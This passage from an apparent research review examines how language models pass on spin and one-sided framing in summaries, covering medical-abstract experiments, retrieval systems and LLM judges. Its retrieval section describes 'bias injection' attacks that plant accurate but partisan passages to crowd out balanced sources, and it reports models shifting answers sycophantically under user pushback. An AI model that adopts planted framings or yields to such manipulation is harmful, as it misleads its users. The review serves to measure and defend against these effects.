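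A favorability score also doesn't separate the descriptions that a summary attributes from those it adopts. A three-way code can record the difference. It applies to each planted characterization, meaning a description that an interested source puts into its material and that a summary may repeat. The summary can leave the description out (absent), present it as the source's view (attributed) or state it as fact (adopted). Here are invented counts for "precautionary" in 100 summaries of each release:

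| Treatment of "precautionary" | Flattering release | Plain release |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 30 | 95 |
| Attributed | 25 | 0 |
| Stated as fact | 45 | 5 |

The model repeated the word "precautionary" in 70 summaries of the flattering release, and in 45 of them (64%) it did so without attributing the word to the company. The plain release doesn't contain the word, so the model must have introduced it itself the five times it appeared in summaries of that release. That leaves about 40 of the 45 cases that can be attributed to the company's wording. Without the plain release for comparison, a researcher would have attributed all 45 to it.

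*JANUS* (2026) uses a related code for text that a model writes on behalf of an institution. A second model compares each sentence with the fact behind it and scores the sentence 1 if the wording favors the institution's goal, −1 if it works against the goal and 0 if it is neutral. Softening a bad fact or adding reassurance counts as favorable. But the slant in *JANUS* comes from a goal in the model's instructions, not from a source, and the code doesn't account for attribution.

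### Spotting spin and resisting it

The main matched-pair experiment on language models comes from medicine. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the 30 pairs of cancer-trial abstracts that Boutron's team had written for its experiment on clinicians. Seven of the models were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight were general models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3, and seven were biomedical models.

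In the first task, the models answered yes or no to whether each of 60 abstracts contained spin. The prompt defined spin and gave examples, such as playing up a secondary outcome. Half of the abstracts contained spin, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The models averaged 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 0.97 (58 of 60), and GPT-4o Mini came second with 0.85. A few models gave the same answer every time. Biomedical training didn't help, since the biomedical models averaged 0.63 and the general downloadable ones 0.64.

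The models then answered the questions Boutron's team had asked the clinicians, including how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. This time the prompt didn't mention spin. On average, the models rated the benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, while the clinicians rated it 0.71 points higher. All 22 models showed a larger difference than the clinicians did.

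Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct on nearly every abstract when asked to detect spin, yet spin still raised its benefit ratings by 2.50 points. Someone choosing a model to summarize medical papers therefore can't rely on its spin-detection score, because the model may recognize a misleading conclusion and still repeat it when given a different task.

Choosing a bigger model doesn't reliably reduce susceptibility to spin. Yun and colleagues tested five families of downloadable models in more than one size, and in four of them the largest version was more susceptible than the smallest. For Llama 3, the effect doubled from 2.20 points in the 8-billion-parameter version to 4.40 in the 70-billion one. In the proprietary families, the larger models were less susceptible, although the differences were small.

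The comparison with clinicians is less secure than the comparison among models, because each clinician read a single abstract and because people and models may use a 10-point scale differently. A model that gives 7 to anything that sounds positive and 3 to anything that sounds negative will show larger differences than a cautious doctor who stays close to 5, even if both understood the trial about equally well. Researchers could check this by giving both groups abstracts of trials in which the treatment clearly worked and trials in which it clearly failed. If the models' ratings of those abstracts also differed several times as much as the doctors' ratings, much of the gap between 3.38 and 0.71 would come from how the two groups use the scale.

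### Spin in plain-language summaries

Ratings are only indirect evidence about summaries, so Yun and colleagues also had all 22 models explain each abstract in words a fifth grader could understand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B then rated the treatment's benefit from these summaries alone. The same three models had also rated the original abstracts, so the calculation in the heater example also works with the paper's figures.

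| Rater | Effect of spin, reading abstracts | Effect of spin, reading summaries | Share that came through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 | 99% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 | 101% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 | 98% |

By this measure, the summaries kept nearly all of the abstracts' spin. The raters differ by almost two points on the size of the effect but agree on the share kept, because a rater that overreacts to spin does so with both the abstracts and the summaries. Which model wrote the summary also made little difference.

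The share could be near 100% even if the summaries dropped the subtler spin. The raters may have reacted mostly to the overall verdict on treatment A, such as "not more effective", which almost any competent summary keeps. The experiment used no human raters, so it also can't show how much the summaries would mislead patients.

One example in the paper is a trial of a treatment for children with leukemia. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote from the abstract with spin that survival was about the same in both groups, but also that girls did better than boys and that "using Treatment A itself was a good thing for survival". It wrote from the rewritten abstract that the treatment "wasn't better than the regular medicine".

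The slant is subtler in OpenBioLLM 70B's two summaries of a brain tumor trial. Both report that the treatment didn't help patients live longer or stay independent, and that it slowed the cancer in the brain. The summary of the abstract with spin ends on that benefit. The other ends by saying that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes, and it mentions side effects, which the first leaves out.

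These summaries would be awkward to code for attribution. The sentence about survival in the leukemia summary begins "The study also found", which is a kind of attribution. But it presents the authors' interpretation as a finding, and a reader wouldn't guess that it was a judgment by people with a stake in the treatment, so "adopted" seems the better code.

### Warning the model

Yun and colleagues tried three ways of making the benefit ratings less sensitive to spin. In the first, they correctly told the model whether the abstract contained spin and asked it to be more skeptical if it did. In the second, they did the same but replaced the correct answer with the model's own earlier answer, right or wrong. In the third, they asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the benefit in the same reply. The table shows how many points spin added to the ratings under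 each prompt.

| Model | No warning | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

Detecting spin first worked better than having the correct label, which is odd because a model's own judgment can't be more accurate than the right answer. Detecting first even helped models that were bad at it. This suggests that part of the improvement came from the warning itself, which may have made the models more pessimistic about everything. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o Mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the abstract with spin, but also from 3 to 2 for the one without. A prompt that warned about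 spin without asking the model to look for it would have tested this explanation.

With the detect-first prompt, AlpaCare overcorrected and rated treatments lower when the abstract contained spin. It was still responding to the presentation instead of the evidence. Yun and colleagues tested these prompts only on ratings, so it is unclear whether they would make summaries less slanted.

Yun and colleagues also tested a semi-synthetic set, made by collecting 150 published abstracts with spin from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research and having GPT-4o rewrite each one without the spin. Average accuracy at spotting spin fell to 0.60, and the best model, GPT-4o Mini, reached only 0.77. Spin raised benefit ratings by 1.99 points. Correct labels for which abstracts had spin reduced that to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it at 2.00. Detecting spin first helped less than it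 had with the cancer abstracts. The result for the models' own labels matters more in practice, because nobody has correct labels for every new paper.

Spin still came through in the plain-language summaries of these abstracts, but the three raters' differences were smaller, between 0.80 and 1.70 points.

### Wording or missing facts?

The paired cancer abstracts contain different information, unlike the two heater releases, because Boutron's team added back results that the original authors had left out, such as the death rates in the breast cancer trial.

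The pair that GPT-4o Mini rated 7 and 3 is a clearer case. The trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. In the excerpts that Yun and colleagues print, the version with spin reports detection rates of 14.4% with the addition and 11.4% without it among women with mildly abnormal earlier test results, a statistically significant difference on a one-sided test. The version without spin reports rates of 21.8% and 19.9% for all the women in the trial, a difference that was not significant. Some of the gap between 7 and 3 is therefore a response to different evidence, although a careful reader would distrust the result for the smaller group.

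Medical researchers have good reason to build their pairs this way. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) follows a classification in which omitting an outcome that didn't support the hypothesis is itself a form of spin. The 3.38 points are therefore a fair measure of the effect of spin as a whole, but not of the effect of wording.

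A model can replace a loaded phrase with a neutral one or attribute it to the authors, but it can't add a result that is missing from the text it was given. If missing results explain most of the effect, better summarizing would help little, and the model would need the full paper or the trial's registration.

The semi-synthetic pairs may come closer to testing wording alone. GPT-4o apparently had only the abstracts, so it could cut or rephrase claims but had no access to unreported outcomes. Still, the results don't establish that wording accounts for about 2 of the 3.38 points and missing facts for the rest, because the two sets come from different specialties and GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in place. Yun and colleagues suspect that it did, noting that a model wrote these versions.

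Putting the missing facts back without changing the wording separates the two more cleanly. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with the reports of large US companies, though without matched pairs. Models condensed 300 quarterly filings to about 4% of their length, and two other models judged whether each filing and summary was good, bad or neutral news for investors. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's summaries changed the judgment for 31.5% of filings. When the judging models reread the same filing, their judgment changed 7.0% of the time, so most of the changes weren't random.

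The summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped the caveats and comparisons, which made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing caveats and comparisons back to summaries that had changed the judgment, 37% of the judgments returned to the original. Adding the same number of random or routine facts reversed only 16% to 19%, so the improvement didn't come just from having more text.

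The same technique would work on a cancer abstract. Researchers could add the omitted outcomes to the version with spin, keep phrases such as "at least as effective", and measure how far the benefit rating falls. They could also add irrelevant results to another copy to see how much of the fall came from extra length.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) used product listings to test the effect of wording directly. They showed models two equally good pairs of headphones and asked which to recommend. One listing said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other stated the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The researchers then raised the price of the pair with the "keep it" listing until the model recommended it only half the time. They also swapped which product got which sentence, and changed the order of the listings because models tend to favor whatever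 comes first.

GPT-4o kept choosing the positively worded headphones until they cost 22.3% more, about $29 on a $130 pair. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B was zero. Both models almost always picked the cheaper of two identical products, so ignoring price doesn't explain the difference. Switching between a percentage and a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o.

The experiment measured recommendations rather than summaries, and used only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. But it shows that wording alone can sway a model, and that the effect can range from large to none between models of roughly the same generation. An average over 22 models, like the 3.38 points for spin, is therefore a poor guide to how any one of them behaves.

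### The same result in the abstract and the discussion

Scientists usually describe their main result more than once in a paper, so each paper contains something like a natural matched pair. The abstract is usually free to read, but the rest may be behind a paywall, so a model answering questions about research may see only the abstract.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether relying on abstracts makes findings look firmer than they are. Thelwall used GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, to identify the main result of each of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model also rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion.

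In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals, where the three sections were about equally confident. In the healthcare and chemistry journals, the claim was strongest in the abstract. A summary that matched the tone of such an abstract would be more confident than the paper's own discussion of the same result.

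Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings with people's, arguing that what matters is how a model reads the text. That is reasonable for this question, but the model read each article whole and rated all three sections in one reply, so it might rate an abstract differently if it saw only the abstract. The study shows that the abstract is a more confident source, but not that this confidence carries over into a summary, because Thelwall didn't have the model write one. To test that, a researcher would give a model each paper's abstract in one run and its discussion in another, then compare the summaries.

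The discussion section isn't necessarily the right standard either, because authors use it to go through limitations, and some of that caution is conventional.

### Newer models and other fields

The models in Yun and colleagues' experiment all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are much stronger evidence of how spin can pass through a model than of how often it does so in late 2026. A brief search found no rerun on 2026 models, and another search found no matched-pair tests of summaries outside medicine. Several studies vary the slant of a company statement or a legal argument, but they measure something other than a summary.

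Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 100 companies' reports on their climate targets to sound greener. The same model scored the originals and the rewrites. The average score rose from 2.96 to 3.20 out of 5 when the instructions required the model to preserve the facts and the length, and to 3.59 when they did not. Some of the smaller increase may be deserved, because the originals were often in poor English and the rewrites were clearer. But the model occasionally invented emissions cuts despite its instructions, so some of the increase is undeserved. Anyone who uses a model to produce matched pairs therefore has to check that the facts match.

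Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, used the same approach on executives' remarks to investors, changing tone and emphasis but keeping the figures. No analyst read the rewritten remarks. Instead, he used a statistical model of past calls to predict how financial analysts would respond. More optimistic remarks raised the predicted earnings forecasts by 0.35% of the share price, but raised predicted actual earnings by only 0.26%. Studies of summaries can use the same method, changing one feature of a company's language at a time, such as its optimism or its talk of risk.

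The best evidence on newer models comes from law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Models decided each case from the facts alone, then decided it again with an argument for the side that had lost. The argument changed between 7% and 19% of the rulings by large proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1), and between 74% and 93% of those by large downloadable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

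That gap is much wider than the one between proprietary and downloadable models in the cancer experiment, and it may mean that the leading proprietary models have become harder to sway. But a ruling isn't a summary, and an argument adds reasons as well as slant, so a model that changes its ruling may be responding to the reasons. The results also depended on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% to 66% of cases when the prompt included its own earlier ruling followed by a user's argument against it, compared with 11% to 18% without the earlier ruling. A model that resists a one-sided document may therefore still change its answer when a user seems to disagree with it.

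Two other studies reach different conclusions about how much presentation matters. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in criminal cases and varied the defendant's background and statement but kept the underlying case the same. The models were harsher on defendants whose background was the opposite of the juror's, and this mismatch had a larger effect than any other single factor. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), by contrast, found that emotional stories had no measurable effect on decisions governed by a rule. When models answered in ordinary prose, the stories changed outcomes by −0.8% (95% confidence interval −4.2% to 2.8%).

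The difference may arise because only one of the tasks gives the model a rule. A model applying a stated rule can set a moving story aside as irrelevant, but a request to summarize a press release includes no rule for handling a word like "precautionary". An instruction to attribute every evaluative description to whoever made it would supply one, and researchers could use the three-way code to check whether models follow it.

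## True but one-sided documents in retrieval systems

In the matched-pair experiments, researchers chose the document the model read. In many products, software chooses it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for a question and a language model answers from them. A typical RAG system splits its documents into passages, uses an embedding model to rank them by how close their meaning is to the question's, and gives the top few to the language model. The ranking measures relevance and doesn't account for balance. If the system searches the open web, anyone can influence an answer by publishing a page that it will fetch, as the heater company does when it posts a press release. Audits have found partisan sites among the sources that public chatbots cite.

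Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*, measured how far one-sided passages without deliberate falsehoods can shift a retrieval system's answers. They added such passages to a collection of ordinary ones and compared the answers before and after. A later version of the paper calls this kind of attack "epistemic bias injection".

### A score for which side a text takes

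To compare the answers, Wu and Saxena needed a number for where a text stands on a question. They start with eight passages that take different stances on it and convert them into embeddings, the lists of numbers that a RAG system uses to compare texts. Each embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds the direction in which the eight points are most spread out. If the passages differ mainly in stance, that direction should run from one side of the argument to the other. A text's polarization score is its position along that direction:

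> PS(text) = *u* · *e*(text)

Here *e* is the text's embedding, *u* is the direction (an arrow of length 1), and the dot means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results.

In this invented example, the question is whether the heater company acted responsibly, and four passages have two-dimensional embeddings. The embeddings vary most along the direction (0.8, 0.6), so a text at (5, 5) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 along that direction.

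| Text | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Passage praising the company | (8, 6) | 10 |
| Passage condemning the company | (−8, −6) | −10 |
| Mixed verdict, mostly about the test | (−3, 4) | 0 |
| Mixed verdict, mostly about refunds | (3, −4) | 0 |
| Answer from ordinary passages | (0, 5) | 3 |
| Answer after one-sided passages join the collection | (5, 5) | 7 |

The one-sided passages shifted the answer's score by 7 − 3 = 4 points. If the answer had instead moved from (0, 5) to (−3, 9), it would have moved just as far, 5 units, but its new score would be 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 9 = 3, so the shift would be zero. This is because the score measures only movement along one direction.

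That direction might not be stance. If the passages had disagreed only mildly about the company but covered very different subjects, the greatest spread would have been between passages about the test and passages about the refunds. The later version of the paper therefore includes a check on 350 passages, in which the polarization scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the passages in the same order. This is good evidence that the score tracks stance as a capable model rates it, but weaker evidence about how human readers would rate the passages and about texts that differ in tone but not in position.

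### How far the answers moved

The main test used 452 open-ended questions on controversial subjects and 4,662 relevant Wikipedia pages, about ten per question. Wu and Saxena added one, five or ten one-sided passages for each question and had the system retrieve five passages in total. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers. Before any passages were added, the average absolute polarization score of its answers was 0.060. The paper gives the shifts as percentages of that figure, and the table converts them back into points.

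| Passages added | One-sided share of the five retrieved | Relevant ordinary share | Shift toward one side | Shift toward the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64% | – | – |
| 1 | 19–20% | 54% | 0.040 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 92–93% | 6–7% | 0.075 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 97–98% | 1–2% | 0.079 | 0.122 |

One-sided passages do most of their damage by crowding out other passages. Five of them took nearly all of the five places in the retrieved results, so the model received little else. Adding five more made little difference because almost no places were left. The omission therefore happened during retrieval, before the model started writing.

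The paper's percentages can mislead when the starting scores are small. On a second set of questions, adapted from the HotpotQA quiz collection, five passages produced a shift of 454%, compared with 125% on the main set. But the average starting score on the second set was only 0.013, so the shift was about 0.059 points, less than the 0.075 points on the main set.

Wu and Saxena conclude that larger models are no more robust, but their results support this only when one-sided passages fill the context. With five added, the answers of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, shifted about as much as the DeepSeek model's. With only one added, GPT-4.1's answers shifted by about 0.025 points, roughly half as much as the DeepSeek model's. A stronger model may therefore be better at weighing one partisan document against four ordinary ones, but this doesn't help when the context contains no ordinary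 documents.

Some of the measured shift is probably random. The formula takes the absolute difference between two answers, so ordinary variation between runs adds to the total instead of canceling out. In a similar experiment, *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that stance changed by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 2 without any manipulated documents, compared with about 0.5 with them. Noise can't explain Wu and Saxena's whole result, because the answers tended to shift in the direction the passages leaned.

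The instructions also matter. As a safeguard, Wu and Saxena's prompt told the model to think critically and "form your own conclusion" rather than summarize the passages. For a study of slant in summaries, this is closer to asking the model to adopt the passages' views, since a model stating its own conclusion doesn't need to write "according to the company". The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the answers would have moved if the prompt had asked for a summary that attributed each view.

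A model's answers might also shift because it responds as if the user believes the material in the prompt and wants agreement. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested this explanation without a retriever, by putting short arguments into the prompt. The 132 arguments covered 30 historical, political and religious questions, and Cisneros-Velarde checked each argument for false information. When the arguments appeared as a block of text before a direct yes-or-no question, the share of questions on which GPT-OSS 120B took the arguments' side rose from 13% to 60%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 10% to 43%.

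Cisneros-Velarde then replaced the arguments with ones from other questions. If sycophancy alone explained the models' agreement, these arguments should have produced about as much of it, but agreement fell in most settings. The content of the arguments therefore accounts for much of the effect. The form of the question matters too, since the same models nearly always stayed neutral when asked to confirm a view with a yes or no. The figures are approximate because there were only 30 questions, so each one counts for more than three percentage points.

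### What a fact-checker finds

One-sided passages would be less of a problem if a fact-checker could detect them. Wu and Saxena ran both kinds of passage through WikiCheck, an automatic checker that compares each sentence with Wikipedia and returns "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info".

| Passages | Sentences it couldn't check | Checkable sentences it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71% | 63% |
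| One-sided, first direction | 69% | 73% |
| One-sided, opposite direction | 68% | 79% |

By this test, the one-sided passages were more factual than the ordinary ones. A system that filtered sources by fact-check score would keep the one-sided passages and discard some of the ordinary ones.

However, the 63% reflects the checker's limitations more than the passages' accuracy. The ordinary passages in the main test were Wikipedia pages, so a checker that relies on Wikipedia should have supported nearly everything in them that it could check. Instead it refuted more than a third. Wu and Saxena suggest that many sentences are true only in the context of their passage and look false in isolation. The one-sided passages may have contained more general statements, which still look true out of context. The result shows that this checker can't separate one-sided passages from ordinary ones. Some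 statements in the one-sided passages may still be false, because the checker had no verdict on about 70% of their sentences and refuted 21% to 27% of the others.

Even a better checker would not flag a passage that is accurate but partisan. Faithfulness metrics also pass such passages. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about RAGAS, a widely used set of metrics for RAG systems.

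### When the starting answer is already slanted

Wu and Saxena define bias as the shift from the answer the system gives when nobody has interfered. With this definition, as with a matched pair, they don't have to say what a neutral answer would be. It also suits a security problem, where the question is what an outsider changed.

The drawback is that the starting answer becomes the standard, whatever its slant. Suppose ten news sites have copied the heater company's press release, and the system's starting answer scores 7 on the invented scale. The measure records no bias until someone publishes the independent test report. If the answer then moves to 3, the measure records 4 points of bias, the same as when one-sided passages moved the answer from 3 to 7.

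Answers can be slanted even without interference. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,907 questions about American politics, each with one article from the left, one from the center and one from the right. One question was about a special election in North Carolina, held because allegations of illegal ballot harvesting had voided the previous result. The answer credited the Republican's win to a rally by Donald Trump and described the scandal only as "controversies related to election fraud".

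Lai and colleagues split the answers into single facts and counted those they class as informationally biased, meaning that only one of the three sides reported the fact and that including it could sway a reader. In tests of eight open models on 500 of the questions, such facts made up 8% to 12% of the answers. Newer and larger models did no better. For example, Qwen3-8B from 2025 had the same 10% as Qwen2-7B from 2024.

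This definition again relies on a comparison, here with the other two articles. If only one outlet had reported the 14 heater failures, the figure could count as a biased fact, although leaving it out would be worse. The labels are also uncertain, because a model assigned most of them and agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.45). So the 8% to 12% shows that supplying all three sides doesn't remove slanted selection, but it doesn't measure how misleading the answers were.

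The paper also claims that models amplify some sides more than others, but the evidence for that is thin. In the main test, four models repeated biased facts from the right 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more often than those from the center. None of these gaps was statistically significant, and several newer models repeated biased facts from the center most often.

Yang and colleagues measure slant as distance from zero, so they don't need a starting answer for comparison. A separate model labels each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the score is the average over 210 controversial questions. When one-sided documents made up an average of 18.9% of the material on a topic, the answers of all four models tested shifted toward the side the documents favored.

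A fixed zero lets researchers say that a system was slanted from the start, but it brings back the problem that Wu and Saxena avoided. A score of zero means that answers in favor and answers against cancel out across the whole set. A system that argued strongly in favor on 105 questions and strongly against on the other 105 would score 0, even though every reader would have received a one-sided answer. An even split is also the wrong result if the evidence on most of the questions points one way.

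### Filtering what the model reads

Fact-checking and bigger models don't solve the problem, so both teams try to fix how passages are selected. Wu and Saxena's filter, BiasDef, starts with the 20 passages that best match the question and gives each a polarization score. It then finds the relevance cutoff where the passages above and below differ most in their lean, and marks those above as suspect. Next it unmarks any whose scores resemble those of the remaining passages, and marks others that closely resemble the suspect ones. It removes the marked passages and gives the model the best five that remain.

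The later version of the paper reports that BiasDef reduces the shift in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6. However, the filter also removes some ordinary passages. When the collection contained no one-sided passages, this lowered the relevant share of the five retrieved passages from 64% to 56%.

BiasDef works best on passages that are both highly relevant and extreme. In the earlier version, when Wu and Saxena added a single passage of this kind, it got past the filter 26% to 29% of the time. Single passages that lacked one of the two properties got through 86% to 93% of the time. That tradeoff is reasonable for a defense against deliberate manipulation, but a press release that calls a halt in sales "precautionary" would probably get through because it is not extreme.

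BiasDef could even make an answer worse, because it identifies passages that differ from the rest without any information about their reliability. If ten sites repeat the company's account and one carries the test report, the filter might remove the report.

Yang and colleagues use a quota instead. A small model classifies the candidate passages, and the system gives the language model two that support the proposition, two that oppose it and one that is neutral, along with an instruction to avoid bias. Across eight settings, this moved the average stance 0.11 to 0.35 closer to zero on their scale from −1 to 1. On a graphics processor, the classification adds about 1.5% to the time needed to write an answer.

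The quota guarantees that both sides appear, which suits questions on which informed people disagree. It would be a poor rule for a question that the evidence has largely settled, because two weak passages would get as much room as two strong ones. It also depends on recognizing which passages favor a side. A classifier might well label the heater release neutral, because it announces a pause in sales and contains no argument.

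Changing the model instead of the documents it reads also has a drawback. Lai and colleagues tried two prompts and two kinds of training on the older models in their study, and these mostly made the answers less informative. One kind of training cut a Qwen model's share of biased facts from 10% to 2.4%, but also cut the share of the neutral facts its answers covered from 54% to 21%.

### Stance is not the same as framing

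The polarization score measures stance. Wu and Saxena defend this choice by arguing that framing is unlikely to change what people believe if it leaves an answer's stance unchanged. That argument is hard to reconcile with the experiments on readers, such as the disease problem and the trial of spin in cancer abstracts.

One could defend the more modest claim that a change in an answer's stance matters more than a change in its framing. Manipulated answers seem to change people's views. Gong and colleagues had 54 students question a RAG system about two topics, and those whose system held manipulated documents ended up more favorable to vegetarianism (0.61 against 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1) and less favorable to colonizing space (0.59 against 0.76). *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to that study, reports that 52% of the students who used a manipulated system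 moved toward the intended stance, with an average shift of about 23%. But neither study included a group that read answers with the same stance and different framing, so neither can show that framing alone is harmless.

In the heater example, neither "The company has begun what it calls a precautionary pause" nor "The company has begun a precautionary pause" states whether the company acted responsibly. Their embeddings probably differ a little, but nothing ensures that the difference lies along the line from praise to condemnation. If it doesn't, the two sentences will get the same score, even though the first attributes the word "precautionary" to the company and the second adopts it.

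Researchers could test whether the method extends from stance to framing by building the direction from matched pairs of flattering and plain releases about the same events, instead of from eight passages with opposing stances. They would find the direction that best separates the two kinds of release, then check whether it also separates new pairs. If it detected only a few adjectives that flattering releases favor, or failed outright, measuring slant in accurate text would require a closer analysis than an embedding provides.

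## Using language models to judge slant

A language model can do that closer reading, and several of the studies described so far used LLM judges, including the three-model jury in *Frame In, Frame Out*. But a judge's score can also reflect the strength of the evidence, the author's name or the wording of the question, so a researcher has to rule these out before treating the score as a measure of slant.

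### Asking for a score

In direct rating, a judge scores one text at a time. This can work well when the slant is obvious. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o rated news segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Its ratings agreed with people's (weighted kappa 0.87) about as well as people's agreed with each other (0.88). Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

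Chatbot answers seem to be harder to judge. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three model judges rated the political stance of 100 answers, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.626 with the average of three people's ratings. That leaves about 60% of the variation in the human ratings unexplained. However, the researchers deliberately chose the kind of answer on which the model judges agreed least.

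The main problem with direct rating is that a judge that reads only the sentence can't tell whether strong wording reflects slant or strong evidence. For example, "The heater did extremely well in testing" is slanted if 14 of 200 units failed, but fair if none of 20,000 did.

Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, first tested GPT-4 Turbo on the 60 cancer abstracts from Boutron's experiment. The model caught all the spin, and it wrongly flagged abstracts without spin in about 9% of its readings of them. It then flagged 44.6% of 663 abstracts from three psychiatry journals. If its false-alarm rate was the same for these abstracts, about 39% of them contained spin. But every trial in the cancer set had missed its primary outcome, so enthusiasm for the treatment was never justified. Some of the psychiatric treatments presumably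 worked, and if the model reacts to enthusiasm, it would wrongly flag abstracts that were justifiably positive, making its false-alarm rate higher in psychiatry.

A researcher can give the judge the evidence along with the text, but direct ratings have another weakness: they bunch on a few numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Such a judge could easily give the same score to two summaries with different amounts of slant.

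The usual alternative to direct rating is pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two texts and picks the one with more of some quality. Licht and colleagues tried both methods on texts that people had already compared: survey answers about immigration, campaign advertisements and statements at congressional hearings. Pairwise comparison matched the human comparisons better than plain direct rating did.

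Direct rating did better still when the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives a 50% probability to 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 8, its plain rating is 6, but the weighted average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.7. This spreads out the scores, but some commercial models don't provide the probabilities. Smaller models trained on as few as 1,000 human comparisons could match or beat both methods.

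Irrelevant features of an answer also affect pairwise verdicts more than direct scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the pairwise verdict in about 35% of cases and reversed the ranking by direct scores in 9%. In another test, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, direct scores tied at least 85% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie at most 7% of the time.

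Some of that sensitivity is useful for measuring slant. An assertive tone doesn't affect whether an answer follows formatting instructions, but it may be part of what makes a summary slanted. The rarity of ties is a more serious problem, because a judge that nearly always picks a winner will usually report a difference in slant even when two summaries are equally fair.

### Thirty versions of the same abstract

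Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, separate wording from evidence by comparing a text with other accounts of the same results. They measure how boldly the abstract of a machine learning paper presents its novelty, scope and importance. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini extracts the methods, experiments and results from a paper and leaves out the authors' narrative.
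2. A model writes 30 new abstracts from that extract, each as a different persona. The personas include a sleep-deprived PhD student, an academic who has had harsh reviews and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Every abstract stays within 15 words of the original's length.
3. GPT-4o reads two personas' abstracts of the same paper and picks the one with the stronger, more sensationalized claims. It does this on 20 papers for each of the 435 possible pairs of personas, which makes 8,700 comparisons and puts the personas on a scale.
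4. GPT-4o compares the authors' own abstract with each of the 30 persona abstracts. The wins and losses determine where the original belongs on the scale.

If a paper's results are impressive, all 31 abstracts can describe them boldly. The original scores high only if it is bolder than other accounts of the same evidence.

The Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into a scale, much as a rating system does for chess players. It gives each writer a strength, π, and assumes that

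> P(A beats B) = π(A) ÷ [π(A) + π(B)]

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit the observed wins and losses. The reported score is the natural logarithm of the strength π, so a strength of 1 gives a score of 0.

The PhD student has a score of 0.976, and another persona, an overly cautious statistician, has −1.840. Their strengths are *e*^0.976 = 2.65 and *e*^−1.840 = 0.16. The chance that GPT-4o picks the student's abstract as the bolder one is therefore 2.65 ÷ (2.65 + 0.16), or about 94%.

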